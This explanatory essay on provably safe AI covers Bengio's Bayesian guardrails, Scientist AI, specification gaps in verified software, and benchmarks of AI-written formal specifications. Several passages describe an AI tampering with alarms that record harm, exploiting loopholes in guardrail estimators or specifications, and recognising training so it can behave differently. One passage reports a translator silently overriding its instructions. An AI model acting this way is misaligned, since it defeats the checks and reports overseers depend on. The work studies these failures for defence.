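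This bound is much more useful against a capable planner than the average is, because it holds for every action at once. Suppose the AI searches until it finds an action that is certain to cause an accident if the runaway theory is true and is harmless otherwise. The average risk of that action is only 0.01, however thoroughly the AI searched for it. The bound over kept theories, like a sound overapproximation, does not weaken as the AI searches longer.

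### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these ideas on a ten-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payoffs. The agent can see which of ten features each arm has, but not which features pay. An arm's expected payoff is the number of paying features it has, and each payoff includes random noise. Each theory specifies which features pay, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 theories, all with the same prior weight.

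The bandit explodes if a payoff exceeds a threshold set at about the expected payoff of a typical best arm. The arms with the highest payoffs are therefore the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the bandit explodes or the guardrail rejects every arm.

An experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes. One used the average risk, one used the single cautious theory from the independent-data theorem, one used the set of kept theories, and one used the true theory, which a real guardrail would not know. Even this last guardrail allowed many explosions when it permitted actions with up to a 10% risk. If every action carried that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be about 93%.

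The guardrail that kept a set of theories depended heavily on *α*. When *α* was near 1, it blocked few actions and the bandit often exploded. When *α* was near 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent was safe but earned little. In between, it performed about as well as the plain average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. The single-theory guardrail was about as cautious as the set with a low *α*.

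The experiment therefore gives no clear practical reason to prefer the set to the average. With a prior weight of 1/1,024 on the truth, the theorem requires an *α* below about 0.00005 for 95% confidence, and at values that small the agent could hardly act. At larger values, the estimate still exceeded the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the safer arms. For arms with a true risk of 0.5, a large *α* usually made the estimate too low.

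### If the true theory is missing

Every one of these bounds assumes that the true theory is in the set. Bengio and colleagues use a coin to show what can go wrong if it isn't. To put numbers on their example, suppose one theory says that the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the other says 10%, and the coin is actually fair. Each heads multiplies the odds in favor of the 90% theory by 9, and each tails divides them by 9. After 100 flips, ten more heads than tails would be unremarkable, but it would put those odds at 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one. Later flips will eventually favor the other theory just as strongly, and the lead will keep switching forever. If heads means harm, a guardrail that uses the leading theory will often report a risk of 0.1 when the real risk is 0.5.

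One reply is to include every theory that anyone could write down. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) let theories be computer programs of any length, which can express every known scientific model. They favor a prior that gives shorter programs more weight. If the weight halves with each additional bit, a 100-bit theory, about 12 characters of text, starts with a weight of roughly 8 × 10⁻³¹. For 95% confidence, *α* then has to be below 4 × 10⁻³².

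Data can make up for such a small prior. Suppose the truth has come to dominate and a rival started with the same weight. If each observation is twice as likely under the truth as under the rival, the rival drops out after about 105 observations. A truth that takes a million bits to write down would need about a million such observations, which is feasible in some fields. But data can't remove a rival that agrees with the truth about everything observed so far and disagrees about a new action. A capable AI will often propose new actions.

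Infra-Bayesian reasoning, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, relaxes the requirement itself. An ordinary Bayesian theory gives a probability for everything. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis *H* is a set of probability distributions, with no claim about which of them is right, and the reasoner judges a policy π by the worst distribution in the set:

value(π) = min over *p* in *H* of E*ₚ*[utility of π]

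For the coin, a hypothesis might specify only that the chance of heads is between 40% and 60% on each flip. This is true of a fair coin, and also of one whose bias drifts within that range in a pattern too complicated to describe. If heads means harm, the worst-case probability of harm is 60%, which is safely above the fair coin's 50%. A hypothesis can likewise describe a reactor in detail and leave the weather unspecified. The reasoner can hold many such hypotheses, and only one needs to be correct about what it specifies.

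Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed-safe AI already allows for this, since its world model returns a set of distributions. Bengio and colleagues list partial theories among their open problems, since these might remove the need for a single model that is right about everything. However, if every set is too narrow to contain the truth, the guarantee fails as it did for the coin.

### If the AI's actions shape the data

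The dependent-data theorems allow an AI's actions to influence its observations, so the bounds stay valid even if the AI avoids informative experiments. But the bounds may never become tight. If the guardrail blocks heating the reactor, nobody observes what happens at higher temperatures. The runaway theory then keeps its weight, and the guardrail could keep blocking a harmless change forever.

Bengio and colleagues suggest learning from a mentor who demonstrates safe behavior. Suppose an experienced operator heats the reactor without an accident. The runaway theory gave that outcome a probability of 0.4, so the theory's weight falls from 0.01 to about 0.004. A second success lowers it to about 0.0016, which is low enough for the theory to drop out of the set at 99% confidence, and the bound falls from 0.6 to 0.02. But if the runaway theory is true, the first demonstration has a 60% chance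 of causing an accident, so the operator needs a good reason, from outside the AI's data, to reject the theory.

An AI might also tamper with the records of harm. Suppose one theory predicts when accidents happen and another predicts when the alarm reports them. The two agree as long as the alarm works, so the data can't distinguish them, and both will very probably remain under consideration if *α* is low enough. If the first theory also counts disabling the alarm as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. Once an attempt succeeds, the recorded data start to shift weight from the first theory, which is the one people care about, to the second.

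### If a neural network estimates the weights

A computer can exactly update the probabilities of 1,024 theories, but not those of every program that might describe the world. Bengio and colleagues would therefore train a neural network to estimate the answers, an approach called amortized inference. Most of the calculation happens during training, so the guardrail can respond quickly when the AI proposes an action.

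The theorems apply to the exact weights, but a network only estimates them and might be wrong. The network also has to work for actions unlike those it was trained on, so the guarantee again depends on how a learned system generalizes. In the reactor example, a network that overlooks the runaway theory misplaces only 0.01 of the total weight, but the worst case it calculates falls from 0.6 to 0.02. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding the set of kept theories is much harder than estimating the posterior, and that an AI proposing actions might learn to exploit loopholes in the estimator.

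One possible answer is to use more computation. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a training objective with exactly one optimal solution, the correct probabilities given the data. They expect more computing power to bring the network closer to that solution, so the system would become safer as it became more capable. If they are right, this would reverse the pattern in the sharp left turn.

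The 2026 paper assumes this convergence in the sense that, as training continues, the share of questions on which the network is off by more than a shrinking margin goes to zero. The share is measured over the questions that users ask the deployed system. The paper allows that after any finite amount of training, the network may still be overconfident on rare questions. A planner that searches for actions with low predicted harm is likely to find some of these cases.

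Computation also can't replace missing evidence. Even a perfectly trained network would output the engineers' weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 for the reactor. If the runaway theory is true, those weights are misleading, and only new data can correct them.

### Scientist AI

Even a well-calibrated estimator could be dangerous if it had its own goals and skewed its answers to serve them. The 2025 paper therefore proposes Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts the world without trying to change it. One component generates theories to explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. People could use the system for research, including research on safer AI, or as a guardrail that estimates the harm from another AI's proposed actions and blocks those that are too risky.

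A guardrail of this kind would not need a hand-written model of the whole world, unlike the gatekeepers that engineers build for machines. But it relies on a learned system's estimate instead of checking a proof as they do, so its safety depends on whether training produces an honest predictor.

LawZero (2025) announced its launch that June as a nonprofit founded by Bengio to develop this approach. In January 2026, Bengio told Fortune (2026) he was "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals. A non-technical overview on LawZero's research page divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the ways a system can act on the world). Scientist AI is supposed to have as much intelligence as possible and little of the other two. The overview also describes a generator that produces ideas and a neutral estimator that checks its output.

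LawZero presented its formal safety case, a 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The paper starts with the training data. If a forum post says that a herb cures cancer, an ordinary language model learns to produce similar text. Scientist AI would store only the fact that someone made this claim, and would estimate the probability that the claim is true. LawZero hopes it will learn to explain what people say, including their lies and ambitions, without imitating them. The paper specifies what this conversion of the data must achieve but provides no finished algorithm for it.

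The other main requirement is consequence invariance. Developers may train the predictor to forecast the effects of its answers, but they may never reward or select it because of those effects. The training data are also fixed, so an answer can't alter the data the current predictor learns from, although its effects may enter a later predictor's data.

Some predictions change what they predict. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail may cause a run on it. The safety case asks for an answer *q* that remains correct after its release:

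*q* = *Q*(event | context, do(release *q*))

Here *Q* is the predictor, and "do" means that *Q* accounts for the effects of releasing its answer. A bank might have a 1% chance of failing if the released forecast is 1%, and a 95% chance if it is 95%. Either forecast would be accurate if released, so honesty alone doesn't determine which one to release. The paper leaves the choice to ordinary code with explicit, auditable rules, such as a preference for the less harmful option.

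Consequence invariance limits steering but doesn't always prevent it. In one of the paper's examples, a marker moves left or right along a line that is symmetric about zero, and the predictor's forecasts influence each step. A consequence-invariant predictor can't pull the marker toward +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull it toward −5 in the same way. But it can pull the marker toward zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

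The guardrail in the safety case withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by more than a set limit. It uses the predictor's average probability over all theories, whereas the 2024 theorem uses the worst case among plausible ones. If the reactor's accident risk is 0.001 without heating and averages 0.009 with it, the log-odds rise by about 2.2. The guardrail would withhold the answer if the limit were lower than that, but an action that is dangerous only under a very unlikely theory would raise the average less and could stay within the limit.

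### The odds of a dangerous predictor

Training might still produce a predictor that hides dangers, even if nothing rewards it for doing so. The paper's main theorem bounds the probability of this at any point in training:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

To define *R*, the paper groups randomly initialized predictors by how far their answers are from the correct probabilities. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The inequality follows almost directly from these definitions, so the important part is the argument that both numbers are small.

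The paper illustrates this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To seriously harm 100 users, the guardrail might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 mistakes is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the paper gives the figure only as a sense of scale.

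This illustration is weakest in assuming that the mistakes are independent. If a single blind spot causes all 10,000 mistakes, the share could be close to 1%. A predictor that had learned to recognize opportunities to cause harm could also make its mistakes together, and a sharp left turn would be a shared cause of this kind. The paper acknowledges that its bound could collapse if dangerous errors line up with the ways equally accurate predictors most easily differ. It argues that nothing in training favors such predictors, which makes the danger less likely, but by an unknown amount.

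Nobody can compute *C* or *R* directly. A search for dangerous predictors can disprove a claim that they are rare, but a failed search doesn't prove it. Almost no randomly initialized network predicts well, so the accurate ones that developers would use are especially hard to sample.

The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's own estimate of harm. It doesn't cover honest mistakes from too little data or computation, deliberate misuse, or agents that developers build on top of the predictor. Many individually acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk, so the paper has to assume separately that even an ideal predictor would be safe over a whole deployment. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer of a system that also includes independent verification and operational controls.

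In one of LawZero's published experiments on existing language models, researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read a particular sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Some could also learn to distinguish random noise from dropout, a technique that switches off parts of a network during training. A model might therefore be able to recognize when it is in training, which would make its good behavior there weaker evidence of how it will behave later.

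The case for Scientist AI remains mostly theoretical. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that it will train and evaluate the system's core components at scale, using computing resources donated by the chipmaker NVIDIA.

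## Can anyone write down precisely what counts as safe?

A world model, however accurate, only predicts what will happen. People also have to state which outcomes are acceptable, and a proof covers only what they remembered to state. Suppose a programmer specifies a routine for sorting numbers by requiring that it always return a list *r* in which:

*r*ᵢ ≤ *r*ⱼ whenever *i* < *j*

Suppose a programmer specifies that a sorting routine must return a list in order. A routine that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list has no two entries that could be out of order. The proof is valid and a verifier will accept it, but the programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

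Some obvious repairs fail too. If the programmer requires only that the output be as long as the input, the routine can return [0, 0, 0, 0] for [3, 1, 2, 2]. If the output must contain the same values, it can return [1, 2, 3], which drops one of the 2s. The right condition is that each number appears exactly as often in the output as in the input. Together with the ordering rule, this leaves one correct answer for every list. But these rules don't limit the running time, so the routine could try every order until one works. For 20 numbers there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and trying them all at a billion per second would take 77 years.

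Sorting has an exact definition that every programmer knows. Safety doesn't.

### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to writing specifications by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded:

- Level 0: There is no specification.
- Level 1: A pool of human judges evaluates the system.
- Level 2: The specification is in ordinary language, and a black-box AI interprets it.
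- Level 3: People write formal specifications by hand for limited properties that are fairly easy to express.
- Level 4: The specification is a logical formula, but neural networks that nobody has interpreted decide what some of its terms refer to.
- Level 5: AI writes the specification in parts, and people audit every part.
- Level 6: People write formal specifications by hand for comprehensive properties, which takes substantial effort.
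- Level 7: The specification captures everything that people might want, in every context.

The 100-megawatt limit in the toy power grid is at level 3. Control engineers routinely write such specifications, for example to keep robots from colliding.

A level 4 specification for a household robot might require it to move slowly within two meters of a person, with a neural network used to identify people. The logic is exact, but the proof assumes the network is correct. If the network doesn't detect someone under a blanket, the robot may speed past them without violating the specification. *Agents as Software* (2026) discusses similar specifications for AI agents, which combine logic with conditions written in natural language.

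Level 7 is far out of reach. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) counts 24 research agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values. People also want different things. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple suggests that stakeholders submit their own specifications and bargain over the resulting plans. If they couldn't agree, one person chosen at random would decide everything. A commenter objects that this gives too much power to fanatics who want heretics to suffer. If one person in 1,000 were such a fanatic, everyone else would face a 0.1% chance of torture by a powerful AI, and may accept very bad terms to avoid it.

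Developers could instead try to infer people's preferences from their behavior. But Dalrymple and colleagues warn that most kinds of data can't determine a person's preferences uniquely, even in unlimited amounts. For example, if someone always chooses tea over coffee, we learn that they prefer tea but not how strongly, so we can't tell what risks they would take to get it.

### Faults in verified software

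*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified research prototypes that keep data consistent across several servers and found 16 bugs. Two were in specifications and three were in the verification tools. The other eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and disk, and most of these made servers crash or hang. The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols, although they searched for more than eight months.

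One of the specification bugs was in a system called IronFleet. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so a server told to add 1 to a counter needs to recognize the duplicate and ignore it. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the feature off, and the program still passed verification. They counted the omission as a bug, but the developers replied that they had known about it and that their definition of correctness did not include this property. The developers added a comment to the code to make this clear.

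A worse fault in the tools meant that if the proof-search program crashed, IronFleet's build system could report that any code had passed, even code that asserted a falsehood.

Amazon Web Services maintains a verified library of basic functions for its software. For *Verifying Verified Code* (2021), Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent a year rechecking it with other tools. They found no new bugs in the library but several in its specifications. One check never ran because it required a number to be both less than *b* − 5 and at least *b* + 5. The mistake may have gone unnoticed for years. Their reports led Amazon to review its other specifications, where it found many similar problems.

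A more recent case involves a data-compression program called lean-zip, which AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that, for any data under a gigabyte:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

On its own, this would also hold for a program that left the data unchanged and compressed nothing. In 2026, the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described an attempt to break lean-zip. An AI agent ran about 106 million automated tests and found no memory errors in the program's own code. It did find a way to crash the part that opens archive files, which nobody had verified. It also found an error in Lean's runtime, the software that Lean programs need to run. When a file's stated size is enormous, a calculation of how much memory to reserve wraps around to a tiny number, much as the sum in the midpoint program did.

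The verified parts held up very well in all these cases. The faults were in what the specifications left out and what the proofs assumed.

Writing a specification can expose mistakes. *Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) turned experts' pseudocode for Paxos, a method for keeping servers in agreement, into a precise specification that a computer can run. This revealed omissions and bugs that could stop the system from making progress. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) also reports many bugs that developers found in their system while writing its specification. But some of the safety violations they corrected existed only in the specification, and the code had other bugs that verifying the specification could not find.

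### Testing a specification

People can test a program against its specification, but it is less clear what to test the specification against. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues that only the user, whose intention exists only in their head, can judge whether a specification is right. Lahiri uses "intent formalization" to mean translating informal intentions into specifications that a machine can check.

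The sorting mistake also occurs in real work. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers labeled it strong, but an empty list satisfies it. It should also have required the result to include every shared element.

An automated test caught this. It starts with examples of correct behavior, changes the outputs to make them wrong, and measures what share of the wrong outputs the specification rejects. For the sorting routine, the correct output for [3, 1, 2] is [1, 2, 3], and four wrong ones are [2, 1, 3], [1, 2], [1, 1, 3] and the empty list. The ordering rule rejects only the first, so it scores 25%. Adding the rule about how often each number appears raises the score to 100%.

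A system called TiCoder generates several versions of a program, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and prompts the user to say which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%.

These methods work when the user knows the right answer to an example. A user can easily say what two short lists have in common, but would find it much harder to judge whether a proposed change to an ecosystem is safe. A harm that nobody has thought of also won't appear among the examples. Most of the results Lahiri surveys concern small, self-contained functions, and Lahiri lists extending them to real-world software as an open problem.

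### What a stronger optimizer finds

Goodhart's law is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Dalrymple and colleagues apply it to specifications. A measurable stand-in for harm may match people's judgments in ordinary situations but fail when an AI optimizes against it. They conclude that an AI with strong planning abilities may need a highly accurate specification.

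The specification for the toy grid required that the line never carry more than 100 megawatts and that supply always equal demand. This was adequate for an AI that could only set the output of the distant plant. Suppose the operators later give a more capable AI control of the switches that connect each neighborhood, and again ask it to cut costs. At a demand of 150 megawatts, the cheap distant plant can supply 100, which leaves 50 for the expensive local plant. The AI can avoid that expense by disconnecting customers who use 50 megawatts. Supply still equals demand, so the plan meets the specification, even if the world model predicts the blackout perfectly.

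Let *P* be the plans that a specification permits and *T* the plans that people would actually accept. An AI that searches all of *P* for the plan that best serves some objective *f* will choose an unacceptable one whenever:

max of *f* over plans in *P* but not *T* > max of *f* over plans in both

A faulty specification can work well for years because a weaker AI may never find the unacceptable plans it permits. This applies to any objective, whether the AI is trying to cut costs or do harm, and the loopholes it finds will be ones that serve that objective.

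### Written rules and trained values

This resembles the failure that Soares expects of trained values. In both cases, people work from situations they have thought of, and the result matches their intentions in those situations but may differ elsewhere. Greater capability then brings the AI into situations where the difference matters. Yudkowsky points out that training doesn't correct a goal that fits every training case. Similarly, verification doesn't correct a specification that is too weak, because each missing requirement makes the proof easier.

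But people can read a specification, argue about it and test it before anyone uses it, which they can't do with a trained disposition. A specification also doesn't change when the AI becomes more capable. If it permits an unacceptable plan, it did so from the start, and careful reviewers had a chance to find the problem.

Trained values have an advantage with concepts that nobody can define. A language model that has read millions of descriptions of people being hurt can recognize many cases that no formula covers. A verifier lacks this understanding and accepts any plan that satisfies the specification as written. The case for written specifications is therefore strongest where people can state what they want in measurable terms.

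### A limit of 80 decibels

Proponents reply that a safety specification doesn't have to describe human values. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes specifying which states a system must not enter, in terms suited to each application, and specifying the task separately. For example, Dalrymple's 80-decibel rule for protecting hearing forbids some harmless sounds, but nobody has to decide what makes a good concert in order to write it. People who want different things may also find it easier to agree on what to forbid.

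Even this rule needs careful wording. Suppose it limits the average sound energy over an hour instead of the level at each moment. Decibels are logarithmic, so a system that saved the whole hour's allowance for one second could reach:

80 + 10 log₁₀(3,600) ≈ 116 decibels

No ordinary music player would do this, but a strong optimizer might if that helped it achieve its objective. The rule also protects hearing only from sound, and some drugs can damage it too.

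A limit on sound works because most of the danger comes through one measurable quantity, as it does with an overloaded power line. Human survival depends on many more things, so Dalrymple's list aims to specify the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water. Dalrymple acknowledges that this is still hard, mainly because someone has to connect human concepts to the physical processes that an AI can affect.

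Kolly and Segerie describe a more general rule proposed by Dalrymple, which would forbid violations of boundaries such as the one between a person's body and the outside world. Formally, the boundary is a Markov blanket, a set of variables through which all influence between the inside and the outside must pass. Dalrymple expects such rules to cover violence and pandemics but not cancer, which develops inside the boundary. However, food, medicine, light and speech also cross the boundary, and people want most of that to continue. Someone still has to specify which crossings are harmful, which is part of the original problem.

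### Specifications that can be fully met

Another reply is to give an AI only goals it can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimizing further once it has done so. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore exclude goals without an upper limit, such as producing as much clean water as possible.

Dalrymple's list adds that even a yes-or-no goal can reward an AI for seeking power, because more power nearly always makes success a little more likely. It therefore caps the score at a reasonable probability, such as 98%:

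score = min(P(success), 0.98)

Suppose a plan for an ordinary water-treatment plant would succeed with probability 0.985, and a plan that also gives the plant control of the region's power grid would succeed with probability 0.9999. The second plan would score higher without the cap, which reduces both scores to 0.98.

But a tie doesn't make the AI choose the ordinary plant. Dalrymple would also penalize plans that make the world diverge from the course it would have taken without powerful AI. This penalty could reward the AI for preventing change, such as changes in people's habits. To remove that incentive, the world model would treat human decisions as deeply uncertain, so that leaving people alone is the best way to limit the worst-case divergence. A commenter asked how anyone would define divergence, since almost anything an AI does has countless small effects on the future. Any definition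 has to specify which effects matter, which depends partly on values.

These measures help only if the AI is trying to maximize the score. A misaligned AI behind a gatekeeper may have a different goal and choose whichever plan best serves it among those that pass the specification. Bounded scores help with an AI that pursues its assigned task too zealously, but a hostile AI calls for either a strict limit on its choices or a specification without serious omissions.

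### Recovery, whole systems and short periods

A specification can also require that a system stay in states from which a backup controller can return it to safety. Ammann considers this easier to verify than permanent safety. It can also be easier to write, because engineers only have to describe one set of states they know to be safe, instead of every way that things can go wrong. For example, the grid's operators know what normal operation looks like. But engineers still have to recognize harms that no backup can reverse. A specification that counts a laboratory as recovered once its equipment is back to normal ignores any virus that has already escaped.

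Some properties are easier to state for a whole system than for its parts. Engineers can write a formula for a car not hitting anything, but nobody can write one for which camera images contain a pedestrian. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving a self-driving car a ranked set of rules, with a smaller core set to follow in situations its designers did not plan for. A rule against hitting people could rank above one against crossing a lane marking. Specifying the behavior of the whole car is simpler, but the proof then has to show that the car avoids collisions even when its camera software makes mistakes.

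If a specification only has to hold for a short period, the system has less time to reach situations that the specification's writers did not foresee. Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple is optimistic about finding rules that would keep people safe for a few weeks. They worry about relying on a partial solution for decades.

A time limit alone leaves a loophole. If a specification requires only that nobody fall ill in the next two weeks, it permits the release of a virus that causes no symptoms for three weeks. The specification must also require that the period end in a state from which people can safely continue. Small permitted changes can also add up. If each weekly plan may lower a reservoir by 1%, a year of plans can leave only about 59% of the water, even though every plan met its specification. A fixed minimum level would prevent this, but only if the people writing the specification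 think to include one.

### Harm through the mind

The hardest harms to specify are those an AI causes by influencing what people think. A commenter on Dalrymple's list gives the example of AI-driven persuasion that leaves everyone effectively insane. The commenter says that to check whether an argument is leading people astray, a specification would need an account of either human values or sound philosophical reasoning.

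Simple rules don't define safety well. A rule against false statements permits an AI to report every accident at one hospital and none at another. A rule against changing people's beliefs forbids teaching. A successful manipulator would satisfy a rule that people must approve of the influence afterward. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that a specification could refer to how a group of wise humans would hypothetically judge an outcome. Someone would then have to define wisdom and predict the group's verdict.

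There is no obvious equivalent of the 80-decibel limit. The closest proposal is the *N*-bit cap on an AI's messages, suggested in the comments on Ammann's post. The commenter adds that the cap should depend on time, because 1,000 hostile bits in a minute may be more dangerous than the same number spread over a year. But a message's length is a poor measure of the harm it can do, since a false one-bit answer about whether an enemy has launched its missiles could start a war.

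Dalrymple's main answer is the rule that a superintelligent system may submit only plans with proofs, not arguments. The world model would also leave human behavior largely unspecified, so the AI could not use it to work out which words would persuade someone. Dalrymple acknowledges that a malicious operator could replace that world model with a detailed model of how human brains respond to language. The resulting plans would probably include persuasion, and Dalrymple relies on governance to prevent this.

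This answer doesn't work for a chatbot, because its purpose is to talk to people. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on almost any fact about the world. For example, eating more potassium is good for many people but dangerous for some with kidney disease. A rule against advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful would avoid this problem, but people would need a reliable way to tell what it believes. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases.

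Ammann accepts that chatbots are a poor fit for the approach. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates set natural language aside when they discuss whether the approach is feasible, but cite the need for guarantees on current or near-future AI when they argue that it is important. The complaint is fair when advocates present the approach as an answer to the dangers of AI in general. A guarantee for a power grid is no less useful, as long as the AI that runs the grid sends commands only to machines. If the AI also explains its plans to the operators, the guarantee does not cover what they come to believe.

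Persuasion could also undermine the other replies. Dalrymple intends his shutdown timer to let people change course periodically, but he notes in his list that this works only if the specification keeps most people "physically and mentally intact". Engineers can measure many threats to people's bodies, but they have no agreed way to measure whether people are still thinking for themselves.

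## What if AI writes the world model and the specification?

Most of the specifications and world models that provable safety needs do not exist yet, and writing them is slow. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains formal specifications for 161 short programming exercises. Each specification took about 25 minutes to write and 15 to review, which adds up to roughly 107 hours. A specification for a power grid or a laboratory would be far longer, and its writers would also need a model of everything it mentions.

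The plans therefore hand much of this work to AI. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models write world models as probabilistic programs, which describe how likely different events are. AI could also propose specifications, criticize people's drafts, and find cases where two drafts disagree. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann accepts that the approach will be ready in time only if people produce formal models and specifications much faster than in the past, and expects AI to provide much of the speedup.

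### What the proof then depends on

In the toy power grid, the line from the distant plant can carry 100 megawatts. Suppose an AI writes the world model and puts the line's capacity at 120. A plan to run the distant plant at 110 megawatts now comes with a valid proof. The checker confirms every step, the gatekeeper sends the plan to the plants, and the line overloads. The verifier has established only that

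*M* ⊨ *S*(π)

which means that the plan π satisfies the specification *S* in the world model *M*.

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes the same loophole in software. If a model also writes the specification, the proof shows only that the program meets whatever specification the model wrote. The proof was meant to avoid relying on an AI's trained dispositions, but if an AI writes the world model *M* and the specification *S*, safety depends on its disposition to describe the world correctly and to write down what people asked for. Soares can then ask why this disposition should survive a jump in capabilities when others do not.

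An AI that writes the world model or the specification might make mistakes, as human engineers do. It might make more of them in fields unlike those it was trained on, which are often the fields where nobody has written a formal model and people most need help. It might also distort the model or the specification to allow something that serves its own goals. Researchers have measured ordinary mistakes fairly well, but they know much less about the other two dangers.

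### Scores on short programs

Most of the measurements concern autoformalization, in which AI translates ordinary language into formal statements. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 189 programming tasks in Lean. One task is to remove the element at a given position from a list. If the program removes the 3 from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], a good specification accepts [1, 2, 4, 5] and rejects results such as [1, 2, 4] and [2, 2, 4, 5]. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3, wrote specifications that were neither too loose nor too strict for 52.3% of the tasks, and correct programs for 72.6%.

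Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* that a system built on Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 86.6% on the same specification task by April 2026. The system splits a description into single requirements and writes tests for each. When a draft specification fails a test, the system can trace the failure to a requirement and repair only that part. Once the draft passes, a language model tries to invent new cases that break it. The system gets the right answers to its tests by running a reference program, which exists for programming exercises but not for determining whether a new molecule is safe.

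CLEVER is a stricter test, in which a model has to write a specification, prove it equivalent to a hidden one written by people, then write a program and prove it correct. In 2025, no system that Thakur and colleagues tested completed every step for more than 1 of the 161 exercises. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave newer AI agents better tools and more time, and the best agent completed 59.

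Much of the remaining gap came from errors in the human specifications. The audit found that 80 of the 161 were arguably wrong, and the CLEVER team accepted all of these findings. A common mistake was writing "*P* and *Q*" instead of "if *P*, then *Q*". For example, a specification for finding the largest number in a list should require that if the list has any elements, the result is the largest of them. If it instead requires that the list has elements *and* the result is the largest, no program can satisfy it for an empty list.

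The AI agents did better than the people. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a defensible specification for 91% of the exercises with a simple prompt and for 98% with more guidance. The agents themselves judged which specifications were defensible, although Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's work and found its reasoning reliable. For short, familiar programs, AI authorship probably reduces honest mistakes. People who object to AI-written specifications can't assume that human ones are a safe standard.

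The audit also shows that a successful proof is weak evidence that a specification is right. When the agents wrote programs and tried to prove that the programs met the human specifications, they noticed only about half of the flawed specifications. In most of the other cases, they produced a valid proof that a program met a flawed specification.

Scores are lower on harder problems. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) used 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site where contestants try to break each other's programs with awkward inputs, and turned those inputs into tests for specifications. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote faithful specifications for 77.8% of the problems, and two other leading models did so for 51% and 58%.

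One of those two, GPT-5.3 Codex, wrote specifications that accepted every valid test case for 76.6% of the problems, but only 57.8% also rejected every invalid one. For nearly one problem in five, the only fault the tests found was that the specification allowed something it should have forbidden. This is the most serious kind of fault for a gatekeeper because it lets bad plans through, while an overly strict specification blocks good ones. In a sample of 187 problems that it had specified wrongly, the model wrote a correct Python program for 153, so its trouble wasn't always with the problem itself.

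Newer models probably make fewer mistakes. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes a check for mathematics problems that have exactly one answer. If a prover can show that two different answers satisfy the formal statement, the statement is wrong. For example, a problem might ask for the positive number whose square is 4. If the translation leaves out "positive", both 2 and −2 pass. The check flagged 1.8% of problems for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, and 5.4% of the statements written by smaller open-weight translators. The real error rates are probably higher, since the check misses any mistake that still leaves only one answer.

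### Less familiar material

Claude Opus 4.6 did well on CLEVER's exercises but scored 51% on the Codeforces problems. Part of the drop comes from stricter scoring, a different formal language and a budget of $2.50 per problem, so it doesn't measure the effect of difficulty alone. But results on mathematics problems also suggest that difficulty matters. Among the statements that passed the prover, the share of unfaithful ones was highest for the AIME, an invitational contest, and lowest for MATH-500, a more general set of problems.

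*LeanSide* (2026) gives a more specific reason for concern. The system translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Most often, the AI silently corrected a small slip, such as a missing matrix transpose, although it had been instructed to preserve the student's meaning even when the student was wrong.

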